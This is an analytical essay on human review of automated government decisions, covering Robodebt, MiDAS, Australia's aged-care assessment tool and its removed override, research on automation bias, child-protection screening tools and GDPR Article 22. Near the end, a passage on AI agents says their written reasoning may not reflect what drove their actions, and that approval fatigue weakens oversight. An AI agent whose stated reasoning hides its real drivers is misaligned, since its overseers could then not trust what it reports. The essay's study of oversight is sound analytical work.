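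In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that an average could not establish her debt. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class-action settlement in 2021, put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. Some people had probably under-reported their income and did owe money, but the agency had not done the checks needed to identify them.

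The scheme also lost money. According to the Royal Commission, the government had expected to save A$4.77 billion. It saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before compensation. The settlement that Murphy approved added A$112 million to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. The law blog barnoldlaw (2021) quotes the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, on the problems people still reported after the scheme stopped. These included delayed reassessments, interest charges and bankruptcy, which a refund does not undo.

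### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using contractor-built software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to make fraud findings automatically. The program looked for mismatches between a person's claim and employers' records. It could also spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, the same mistake Robodebt made over a longer period. It then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they did not answer within ten days, the program could issue a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the agency could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

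Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a mismatch between two databases is weak evidence of that. An employer may have typed the wrong date. An official has to find out why the records differ before she can honestly call someone a fraudster, but MiDAS made findings of fraud without anyone checking.

The agency stopped making findings this way in 2015 and later reviewed them. It first examined 22,427 findings that the program had made alone and judged 93% of them wrong. In a fuller count of 40,195 such findings, 85% were wrong, according to press reports. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong.

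The error rate was roughly half as high when staff were involved, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from their checks. Suppose the program flags 1,000 people, of whom 150 committed fraud, so 85% of its accusations are false. To lower that rate to 44% by checking these cases, staff would have to do excellent work, clearing 732 of the 850 innocent people without clearing any of the 150 guilty ones. But the rate would also be 44% if staff checked nothing and happened to receive stronger cases, in which 560 of every 1,000 people were guilty.

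The figures also cover only people whom the agency found to have committed fraud, so they leave out anyone whom staff cleared earlier and any fraud that the system missed. A finding might also count as wrong because the agency had no evidence of intent, even if the person had lied. Still, 44% is a dreadful error rate for accusations of fraud, and human involvement clearly did not make these findings reliable. Officials also took part in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly branded thousands of parents as fraudsters. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay US$20 million to settle a class action over MiDAS.

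### A grant that depended on bank records

In South Africa, the disputed decisions were about the Social Relief of Distress grant, a small monthly payment for adults with almost no income. People had to apply online, and software checked their details against government databases and their bank accounts. Anyone who received more than R624 in a month did not qualify. If a woman borrowed R700 from her sister to pay for a funeral, the check could count the loan as income, and she would lose that month's grant.

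The Institute for Economic Justice, a research group, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. It rejected the broad definition of income and the requirement to apply online. It also objected that people could not give the appeal body new evidence. Without evidence such as the sister's letter, that body can only compare the same bank record with the same limit. The government sought permission to appeal against the ruling.

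### A real version of Mrs Hale's scoring table

Since 1 November 2025, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has determined how much home care the Australian government will fund for an older person under its Support at Home program. The dispute is about how the software uses the facts about each person. The facts themselves are less of a problem than in the debt schemes, because a trained assessor collects them directly from the person.

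The assessor visits or telephones the person. According to *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's report on a Senate hearing, assessors do about 24% of assessments by telephone, and a complex case can take up to three hours. The assessor fills in a long questionnaire, using whichever of 11 clinical tests the case calls for, such as those for mobility, memory and mood. An algorithm, which the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes as rules-based, then places the person in one of eight funding levels. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which determines how long they will wait. Finally, an official called an assessment delegate issues the decision.

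Assessors can write notes in free-text boxes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. The notes help the assessor draw up a support plan once the level is fixed. If Mrs Hale lived in Australia and the questions did not capture the danger of her staircase, her assessor could describe it in the notes, but that would not get her any more care.

Annual funding runs from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, and an error of one level can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The article says the best way to build such an algorithm is to assess many people, record the care they receive, and check whether it produced good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. The designers used experts' estimates of how much support people would need, based on those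 people's answers.

According to the same article, the errors of the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. If each test were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake in a full set would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. The real risk of a wrong result is lower, since few people take all 11 tests and a small mistake may not change the level. But the total can still be wrong even when each test is fairly accurate, so somebody needed to check it against people's actual care.

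### How the override disappeared

At the Senate hearing, officials described a small trial of the tool in 2022, in which actors played older people, and a national trial in 2023. Assessors could override the tool in the early trial, and they told the department that they valued the free-text boxes. In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override. Yet Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance had promised assessors an override. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law show that it planned to announce the final limits on 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend some short-term services or residential care.

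The same papers include a review of the 2023 trial data by the consultants Taylor Fry. Fewer than 3% of the trial's 22,002 assessments included the incontinence scales or the depression scale, probably because few people met the criteria for those tests. That is at most 660 people, a small sample for working out how such needs should affect funding. The consultants thought it prudent to run a classification system for a time without letting it determine anyone's funding. Their review did not cover whether the tool performed well enough to replace a human decision-maker. Although the department gathered a lot of data, the trial is not evidence that it could safely drop the override.

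The legal basis for the ban on overrides was unclear even to legislators. Scarr (2026) said in *Senate Speech* that he found the ban on page 37 of a user guide, and that the rule the guide cited did not mention overrides. He sat on the committee that had scrutinised the rules, and nobody had told it about a ban. The department answers that the Aged Care Act requires delegates to classify people by the method that the rules prescribe. If that method is an algorithm, a delegate who substitutes her own view is not following it, so the rules can ban overrides without mentioning them.

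Officially, the delegate still makes the decision. Julia Atkinson, a departmental official, told the senators, "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm". She said that the delegate checks whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly. This can catch a wrong answer on the form, and delegates can now return a form with errors to the assessor. But the check cannot catch a wrong level when every answer is right, which leaves the delegate no better placed than Mrs Hale's caseworker.

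### The department's case for consistency

The department argues in its defence that the old system was inconsistent. Greg Pugh, another official, told the hearing that people with similar clinical needs had received very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20% to 25% of packages at the highest of the old system's four levels, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. He also said that some people had been allocated more than they needed, and that A$4 billion of unspent money had built up in their packages.

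These are good reasons to want less discretion. Populations differ from place to place, but it is hard to believe that needs differ so much. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because a person may be unable to spend her package if no nearby provider has staff to send. The algorithm also makes only the last step consistent, from the answers to the level. Two assessors can still score the same woman differently, especially if one has only spoken to her by telephone. In HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026), the minister, Sam Rae, correctly says that the algorithm relies on what assessors record, so their inconsistency can still affect the level a person receives.

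An assessor who can't change the level might also be tempted to change the answers. If she thinks a client needs level 5 and the tool returns level 4, she can score the client's walking as slightly worse than it is and run the tool again. An override would leave a record of her disagreement, but an altered answer would look like any other and corrupt the data the department uses to monitor the algorithm.

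### What the requests for review can tell us

According to Liao, people made 989 requests for review of IAT decisions between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the 2024–25 financial year under the old system. The monthly rate rose roughly tenfold. By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. Some of the increase may come from publicity, or from people who dislike a new system regardless of its results.

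| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| No outcome given | 65 | 11% |

The department changed 22% of the decisions, or 59% counting only the 224 requests that ended with a decision either changed or affirmed. The higher figure is the fairer measure of how people did once somebody had considered the substance of their case. Neither figure is the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, and a reviewer may have changed a level only because an answer on the form was wrong.

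The small number of requests is not reassuring either, because many of the people assessed were frail and often did not know how the tool had scored them, which left them little basis for a challenge. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If it kept up that pace, fewer than 1% of people asked for a review. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers earn more when clients have larger packages, so a neutral reviewer should examine those cases before anyone relies on them.

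The cases of people with motor neurone disease, which can disable someone within months, are better evidence of a fault. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent these cases were, so the program made the same kind of mistake across a whole group, as it did with the people with dangerous stairs. In June 2026, seven months after the launch, the government gave people with the disease a priority route. An assessor at the bedside could have seen the problem on the first day. The route also helps only people with that diagnosis. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a family who complained to the Ombudsman because their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

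### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his investigation on 26 October 2026 and concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that assessors had no legal authority to replace the tool's decisions, and that the public could not tell from the available information how the tool turned answers into results. The department had published details of the funding algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use those details to reproduce a result.

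He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to give people subject to automated decisions a way to seek review, a plain-language explanation and access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. The department cited the 2023 trial and the assessments of 2024–25 in reply. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian, adds that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. That undermines the department's defence, because if it trusts assessors only to enter the facts, it should at least make sure they are competent to do so.

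Anderson showed that the department had not justified its confidence in the tool. He did not test how often the tool's clinical results were wrong, or show that the old assessors did better. In remarks quoted by the newspaper Orange City Life, he said that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness and consistency. To find out whether the tool is accurate, researchers would need to take a random sample of older people, have independent clinicians assess them without seeing the tool's results, and track what happened to them afterwards.

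### The fight over restoring the override

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that only Labor, the governing party, voted against it. According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had understated someone's needs or priority. This override would increase spending even if assessors' mistakes were random, because they would raise awards that looked too low but leave those that looked too high.

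Rae put the cost of the bill at between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and said that it would lengthen waits to about five months. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. They are also hard to reconcile with Rae's statement that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a small number of people. About 390,000 people had ongoing packages at the end of June. Moving all of them up a level would cost between A$2.1 billion and A$7.8 billion a year, so Rae must be either counting several years or assuming that assessors would raise a great many awards. If they would, the government needs to know whether the assessors are too generous or the algorithm sets awards too low.

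His alternative was to let a delegate refer an unusual case to the head of the department, who could use their own discretion. EconoTimes reports that the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027 and will publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. Anderson recommended a broader change, a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its own route.

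The route may work for people whose cases are obviously unusual. But a delegate must first notice the problem and think it exceptional enough to send to the top of the department, and a long queue of assessments gives her a strong reason not to. ANAO reported that the wait for a first assessment already averaged 53.5 days in October 2025. An award that is one level too low probably won't look exceptional, even though the mistake could cost the person A$10,000 a year.

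In November 2026 a Senate committee published an interim report on the home-care program. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of reporting by the broadcaster ABC, says that the committee called for an immediate change in the law so that clinicians could override the algorithms at the point of assessment. Since the committee was still asking for this change, the Senate's bill had probably not become law. The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The committee extended its inquiry until November 2027, and Labor's senators reserved their comments until then.

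### Automated decisions that people accept

Full automation can also work well. In the Nordic countries, tax agencies calculate most people's income tax from figures supplied by employers, banks and pension funds, then send each taxpayer a completed return. Since 2008, taxpayers in Norway who agree with the return have not had to reply. Millions of people accept these decisions every year without an official looking at their files.

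Such a system would serve Daniel well if his country had one, because a tax on yearly income is the same whether he earned his A$26,000 in six months or twelve. Robodebt used the same kind of record to work out people's income in single fortnights, which a yearly total cannot show. A person checking the arithmetic would have found no fault in it, because the mistake was using a yearly figure for a fortnightly rule. Somebody should have caught that before the first letter went out.

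The Nordic figures are also reliable. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) analysed an experiment in which the Danish tax agency audited thousands of randomly selected taxpayers. They under-reported almost none of the income that employers and banks had already reported for them, but a good deal of the income they declared themselves. The auditors were mainly looking for unpaid tax, so the results are weaker evidence that nobody paid too much. But overcharged taxpayers have a strong reason to complain, and they can see and correct each figure before the bill becomes final.

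A Norwegian taxpayer who ignores the tax return she is sent will most likely pay the right amount. When people ignored letters from Robodebt or MiDAS, the agencies took their silence as permission to rely on a guess, and then demanded money from them. Proceeding without a reply can save people trouble or ruin them, depending on how good the figures are and what the agency does with them.

Student loans in Norway are a similar case. The state loan fund, Lånekassen, turns part of a student's loan into a grant if she passes her exams and her income stays below a limit. Universities report the exam results and the tax agency reports the income, so software can apply the rule without any need for judgment. Human review of each conversion would add little, although students still need someone to contact if a university sends the wrong result.

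Automation can fail even in a well-run tax office. Denmark's tax authority also automated the collection of public debts, but had to shut down the system, EFI, in 2015 after lawyers found that it had been collecting debts unlawfully. The debts came from many public bodies, fell under different rules and had unreliable records. Income tax automation has been criticized too. Finland's parliamentary ombudsman objected in 2019 that automated tax decisions lacked a proper basis in law, and parliament supplied one in 2023. That dispute was about legal authority and did not involve large numbers of people paying tax they didn't owe.

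Home care has no equivalent of the employer's wage report. The closest substitute is the account of an assessor who has visited the person's home, but in the Australian system the assessor's free-text notes do not affect the level of care.

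## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose a program gets 50 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. If she corrects 40% of those errors, she fixes 20. If she also wrongly changes 3% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 28 or 29 errors, and the total rises to 58 or 59. For review to reduce errors here, she would have to wrongly change fewer than about 2.1% of the correct decisions.

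An agency that doesn't know its program's error rate can apply the same condition by checking whether more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. This reviewer changed 48 or 49 results, and only 20 of the changes were improvements. The rule assumes that she fully corrects any wrong result she changes and that all mistakes do equal harm, but some mistakes are often more harmful than others. If the 20 improvements reversed false accusations of fraud and the other 28 or 29 changes let through small overpayments, most people would want her to keep reviewing.

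Managers learn very little from how often a reviewer agrees with the program. If a program gets 50 of 1,000 results wrong, a reviewer who changes 50 results agrees with it 95% of the time, whether she corrects all 50 errors or changes 50 correct results and leaves 100 errors. A reviewer who changes 100 results at random will typically fix 5 errors and create 95. As long as the program is right more than half the time, anyone who overrides it without being able to tell correct results from wrong ones will make things worse.

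### Forty-one policies and the evidence behind them

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which none of them defines precisely. He found that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do the checking these policies require. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe, and they shift the blame for failures from the managers and vendors who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

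He cites evidence that London police officers using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Other research he cites casts doubt on the usual remedies. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and people who can see how a model works may become worse at noticing its errors. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In experiments, seeing a risk score also led judges, law students and lay people to give risk more weight relative to everything else they were supposed to consider.

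Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had himself put the system's error rate at 96%. At that rate, an officer has to reject 24 of every 25 matches, which requires a proper investigation each time. Someone in charge had to decide whether such a tool was worth having, and the arresting officers had not made that decision.

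Green's 41 documents are not a random sample (ten concern disputed American risk tools), and several of the experiments he relies on recruited lay people online. He also argues that agencies adopt a program because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. This is a serious problem if the reviewer sees only the facts the program uses. But if she knows about a staircase that is missing from the program's data, she can predict worse on average and still be right to overrule it. Green is surely right, though, that an agency relying on reviewers should have evidence that they help. He proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm publicly before using it.

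### Whose advice do people follow?

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to miss a problem because the program didn't flag it (an omission error) or to act on a false alarm (a commission error). People sometimes show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and stop listening to a program after seeing it make a mistake, even though it is still more accurate than they are. A reviewer may also show selective adherence, following advice when it fits what she already believes, including her stereotypes.

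Researchers in the Netherlands tested for automation bias by giving people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias, though participants may still have given too much weight to advice from either source. In another experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether they believed a person or an algorithm had made it.

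When the researchers repeated the experiment with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor the ethnic pattern. The childcare-benefits scandal had just made discrimination by algorithm a national issue, which may have made the civil servants more cautious. If so, the effect may fade, and an agency can't count on a recent scandal to keep its reviewers alert.

*'Just like I thought'* studied Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition, and explanations made no difference to how much they trusted the system. Officers like these can correct a faulty program when their intuition is good. But they will also disregard a fair program when their intuition is bad, even though an agency might have bought it for those cases.

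Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether people notice when a system discriminates. In their experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory. According to the researchers' conference summary, the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but not bias by nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in its account of the work that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

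These professionals went against the advice almost half the time, so they were not rubber-stamping it. But they rejected fair and unfair advice equally often, much like the reviewer who changes results at random. It is hard to blame them, because a banker who sees one recommendation to refuse one foreign applicant cannot know that the system refuses foreigners more often than equally good local applicants. Seeing that pattern requires comparing many results, which is an auditor's work.

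HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment with a similar result. The 528 participants screened job applicants with simulated AI recommendations and mirrored the system's racial preferences, even when those were only moderate. But the hires were imaginary, and a manager who has to work with the person she chooses might check more carefully.

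*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do well where people had been better than the AI, and badly where the AI had been better. The experiments date from before the middle of 2023, so few of them involved anything like today's language models. The pattern still makes sense, because someone who is usually less accurate than a program, and can't tell when she is the exception, will spoil more results than she fixes.

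### Two child-protection hotlines

The strongest evidence for human reviewers comes from American child protection. When somebody reports a family to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave its workers a program that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be placed in foster care or be reported again. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

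For a time, a fault in the program gave some families the wrong score. The program failed to retrieve certain facts from the county's databases and often recorded a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study 11,802 reports. They recalculated the score each family should have had, then checked whether the workers' decisions followed the correct score or the one on the screen.

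The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and to about 30% of the rest. They had not seen the correct score, so they must have noticed the danger from the call or the family's records. The results of the visits suggest that they were right, because the county then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

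The workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families whose cases carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those whose cases carried it by mistake. Below the top band, they gave little sign of noticing inflated scores. A child-protection agency may prefer this imbalance, because missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary investigation. A benefits agency with the same imbalance in its fraud checks would accuse many innocent people.

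The hotline workers and the bail judges had to catch different kinds of mistakes, which seems to explain why the workers did well while 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The hotline program had miscalculated its score, and workers could still find the facts it had missed in another part of their computer system. The judges were given a correctly calculated prediction and had to guess when it would turn out wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured agreement with the correctly calculated score, which might itself be a poor guide to some families. Their study is therefore good evidence that people can catch faulty data when they have the original records, but rather weak evidence that they can predict better than a sound model.

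*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in another American county, using a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could look up the tool's score, from 1 to 20, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, though the teams did not investigate more families overall.

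The teams' gains did not come from obeying the score, since access to the tool did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children. The notes teams wrote during their discussions suggest that the tool freed them from searching through a family's history, so they could think about what had changed and whether a visit would help. An investigation may add little even when a child is at high risk, perhaps because a social worker already sees the family every week. The score predicts the risk, so the team still has to judge the benefit of a visit. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including those where the team had recorded doubts.

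This is impressive, particularly because the researchers measured harm with hospital records that the agency didn't produce. But the trial only compared teams that had the algorithm's score with teams that didn't. The law and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated from simulations that teams with the score would have outperformed the algorithm alone, but the simulations depend on assumptions about families nobody investigated. Their findings on inequality are also tentative. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but the change was not statistically significant, and only 4% of the sample were Black.

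### Officials present, errors uncaught

Outside child protection, agencies have had people review automated decisions for years, with little sign that they caught mistakes. Advisers in Poland's job centres changed the program's category for fewer than one job seeker in a hundred. If 5% of the categories were wrong, the advisers caught less than a fifth of the errors, even if every change they made was right. Such a low rate would be harmless if the program were almost never wrong, but that seems unlikely for software that sorted unemployed people into three groups using a questionnaire.

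Staff were involved throughout the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications for risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that lacking Dutch nationality raised a person's score, and that officials got no information about why the model had given a family a high score. An official who knows only that a family's score is high will probably look for something to justify it, and can easily find a missing signature or receipt.

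The authority then often reclaimed the family's entire benefit over a small paperwork fault. The country's highest administrative court accepted this harsh reading of the law until October 2019. An extra reviewer would have applied the same reading, just as officers in Australia's earlier manual scheme used the same false average as the Robodebt program. In Michigan, 44% of fraud findings were wrong even when staff were involved.

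Software can also restrict a reviewer without recommending anything. The US Social Security Administration's electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) leads disability examiners through the steps of the legal test, and they record their findings on its screens. This stops examiners from skipping a step, but it also limits what reasoning they can record. If an examiner has a reason that fits none of the tool's questions, the file will still look complete, and the next official to open it may never learn of that reason.

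### Language models and agents

When a program estimates a risk score for a family, the reviewer decides whether the score makes sense given what she knows about them. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that language models remove this division of labour. When a model summarises a file or assesses a case, it does the analysis that the reviewer would have done and presents the result as fluent prose. To find a mistake, she must either already know the right analysis or work it out herself.

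Good prose can also make mistakes harder to catch. People are more inclined to check a number than a well-written assessment, which reads like the work of a competent colleague. Clear reasoning from a real colleague is some evidence of a sound conclusion, but Relins and Birks cite experiments with nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models, in which techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A reviewer who takes good writing as a sign of good judgement, as most of us do, could trust the wrong assessments.

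From this they conclude that agencies can't have both the time savings of automated analysis and the safety of meaningful review, because real checking takes the time that automation was supposed to save. Their paper, a preprint about policing, has no new data, but a rough calculation shows how far the argument holds. Suppose an official spends 30 minutes on a home-care claim: 12 reading the notes, 10 writing a summary and letter, and 8 deciding. Now suppose a language model does the writing.

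| How she works | Minutes per claim | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Does everything herself | 30 | 0 |
| Reads the notes, checks the model's draft (3 minutes), decides | 23 | 7 |
| Reads only the model's summary (2 minutes), decides | 10 | 20 |

If she reads the notes, she still saves 7 minutes, or nearly a quarter of her time. Review and some time savings are therefore compatible, and the claim as Relins and Birks put it is too strong. But reading the notes takes up most of the saving. She needs those 13 minutes, the difference between the last two rows, to be able to notice that the summary left out the staircase. An agency that approved the purchase on a promise of saving 20 minutes per claim has implicitly planned for its staff not to read the notes.

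Better design could recover some of those minutes. If the model links each statement in its summary to the line it came from, an official can quickly catch an invented fact. She can't catch an omission that way, because a missing fact has no link. The agency could instead have staff handle a random tenth of claims without summaries and rely on summaries for the rest, for an overall average of 12 minutes a claim. It would then learn how often the summaries mislead people, but nine claimants in ten would have no protection from a bad summary.

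The child-protection trial is consistent with this. The tool led to better decisions, but social workers still read the files and held their meetings. Grimon and Mills mention a similar tool at another agency, where researchers found that teams spent only slightly less time on discussion. Both tools produced a simple score, the kind of output that Relins and Birks think people can oversee. Neither result offers much support for using a language model to cut staff.

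Agents, which take actions as well as write text, add to the reviewer's load. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying attention to what they approve. If an agent handling home-care claims asked for permission 12 times per claim, for example to request a medical record or close an enquiry, a caseworker with 40 claims a day would get 480 requests. At one minute each, these would fill an eight-hour day and leave her no time to consider how much care anyone needs.

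To judge a request properly, she would also need to know what the agent has done so far and what it plans to do next. That information may be spread over pages of machine-written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect what drove the agent's choices. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so a careless approval might train a later model to treat the action as a good one. They wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers and chatbot users. But programmers can at least run the code to see whether it works, while a caseworker has no equivalent test for an award of five hours.

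Reviewers may also lose the skills that review depends on. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over in the hardest cases. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so something else may have caused the fall. But a fall of that size in a few months is worrying, and few welfare agencies measure their caseworkers' skill closely enough to notice one.

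### When review has worked

The hotline workers in Allegheny County had several advantages over the Polish advisers. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still consult the original records, had time to do so, and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Because the researchers studied past decisions, they couldn't test how much each advantage mattered. Nobody knows yet whether workers who have always had the score would catch its errors equally well.

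Reviewers need enough time to check the machine's work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They had better experiences when they looked for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades. These were small workshops about exam marking, but a caseworker with a full queue faces much the same choice between checking every case quickly and concentrating on some. An agency without time to review every file properly would do better to review fewer files carefully.

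The reviewer also needs information that did not come through the program. The hotline workers had the call itself, and the teams in the trial had the allegation and several sources of family history. Looking at this evidence before seeing the program's answer probably helps. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm after committing to a provisional decision of their own. But a reviewer who forms her own view of every case does nearly all the work that the program was meant to save. An agency could reserve this method for decisions that would do serious harm if they were wrong.

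Formal authority to override a program matters less than whether staff are free to use it in practice. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label, but they still rejected about a third of them. The Polish advisers also had formal authority, but some of their managers discouraged them from using it. An agency can therefore ask staff to justify overrides, provided that it doesn't hold each one against them. But if staff have to give reasons only when they disagree with the program, agreeing will always be the faster way to get through their cases.

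Feedback on outcomes has the least direct evidence behind it, although it is hard to see how a reviewer could improve without it. A hotline worker can find out what happened when she sent an investigator, but when she didn't send one, she may hear nothing unless the family is reported again or a child is hurt. A benefits officer hears from people who appeal but not from those who give up. With only these sources, a reviewer could make the same mistake for years and think her overrides were working well.

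Agencies can create better feedback by planting test cases. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. A benefits agency could add files with known errors to a reviewer's queue and count how many she catches. It would also need to add correct files and count how many she wrongly changes. The agency would need about 1,400 correct files to show reliably that a reviewer who wrongly changes 3% of them is above the break-even point of 2.1%.

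Checking just the overrides takes less work. The agency could draw 100 of them at random and ask a second official to decide each case again, without telling her which answer came from the program and which from the reviewer. If she agrees with the reviewer in 70 cases, review is very likely reducing errors. If she agrees in only 30, it is very likely adding them. The margin of error with 100 cases is about ten percentage points either way, so a result near 50 would not show whether review helps. She also has to go back to the original evidence, and phone the claimant where necessary, or she will miss whatever the first reviewer missed.

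## What does the law require?

Martin Reid, an invented claimant, applies for a disability benefit. A model trained on past claims processes his answers and 40 pages of medical evidence, then recommends refusal. An official with the authority to override the model opens the file, approves the refusal thirty seconds later and signs the letter. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on where Martin lives. In several places, it also depends on whether the official's thirty-second review counts as a human decision.

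Legislators can ban solely automated decisions and list exceptions, or allow them if claimants get certain safeguards. They can also require developers to build systems that people can oversee, or merely require agencies to disclose that they use software. Many governments combine these approaches. Nearly all the rules concern whether a person is present or available, rather than whether that person's review reduces errors.

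### A ban with exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing someone a benefit clearly does. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such a decision must contain "suitable" safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them.

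A benefits agency will nearly always rely on a law, because it has no contract with Martin and his consent would hardly be free if refusing meant going without the benefit. A GDPR recital, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself, recommends human intervention in his situation too. Even so, the article gives a firmer guarantee of human review to someone refused a loan by a bank than to someone refused help by the state.

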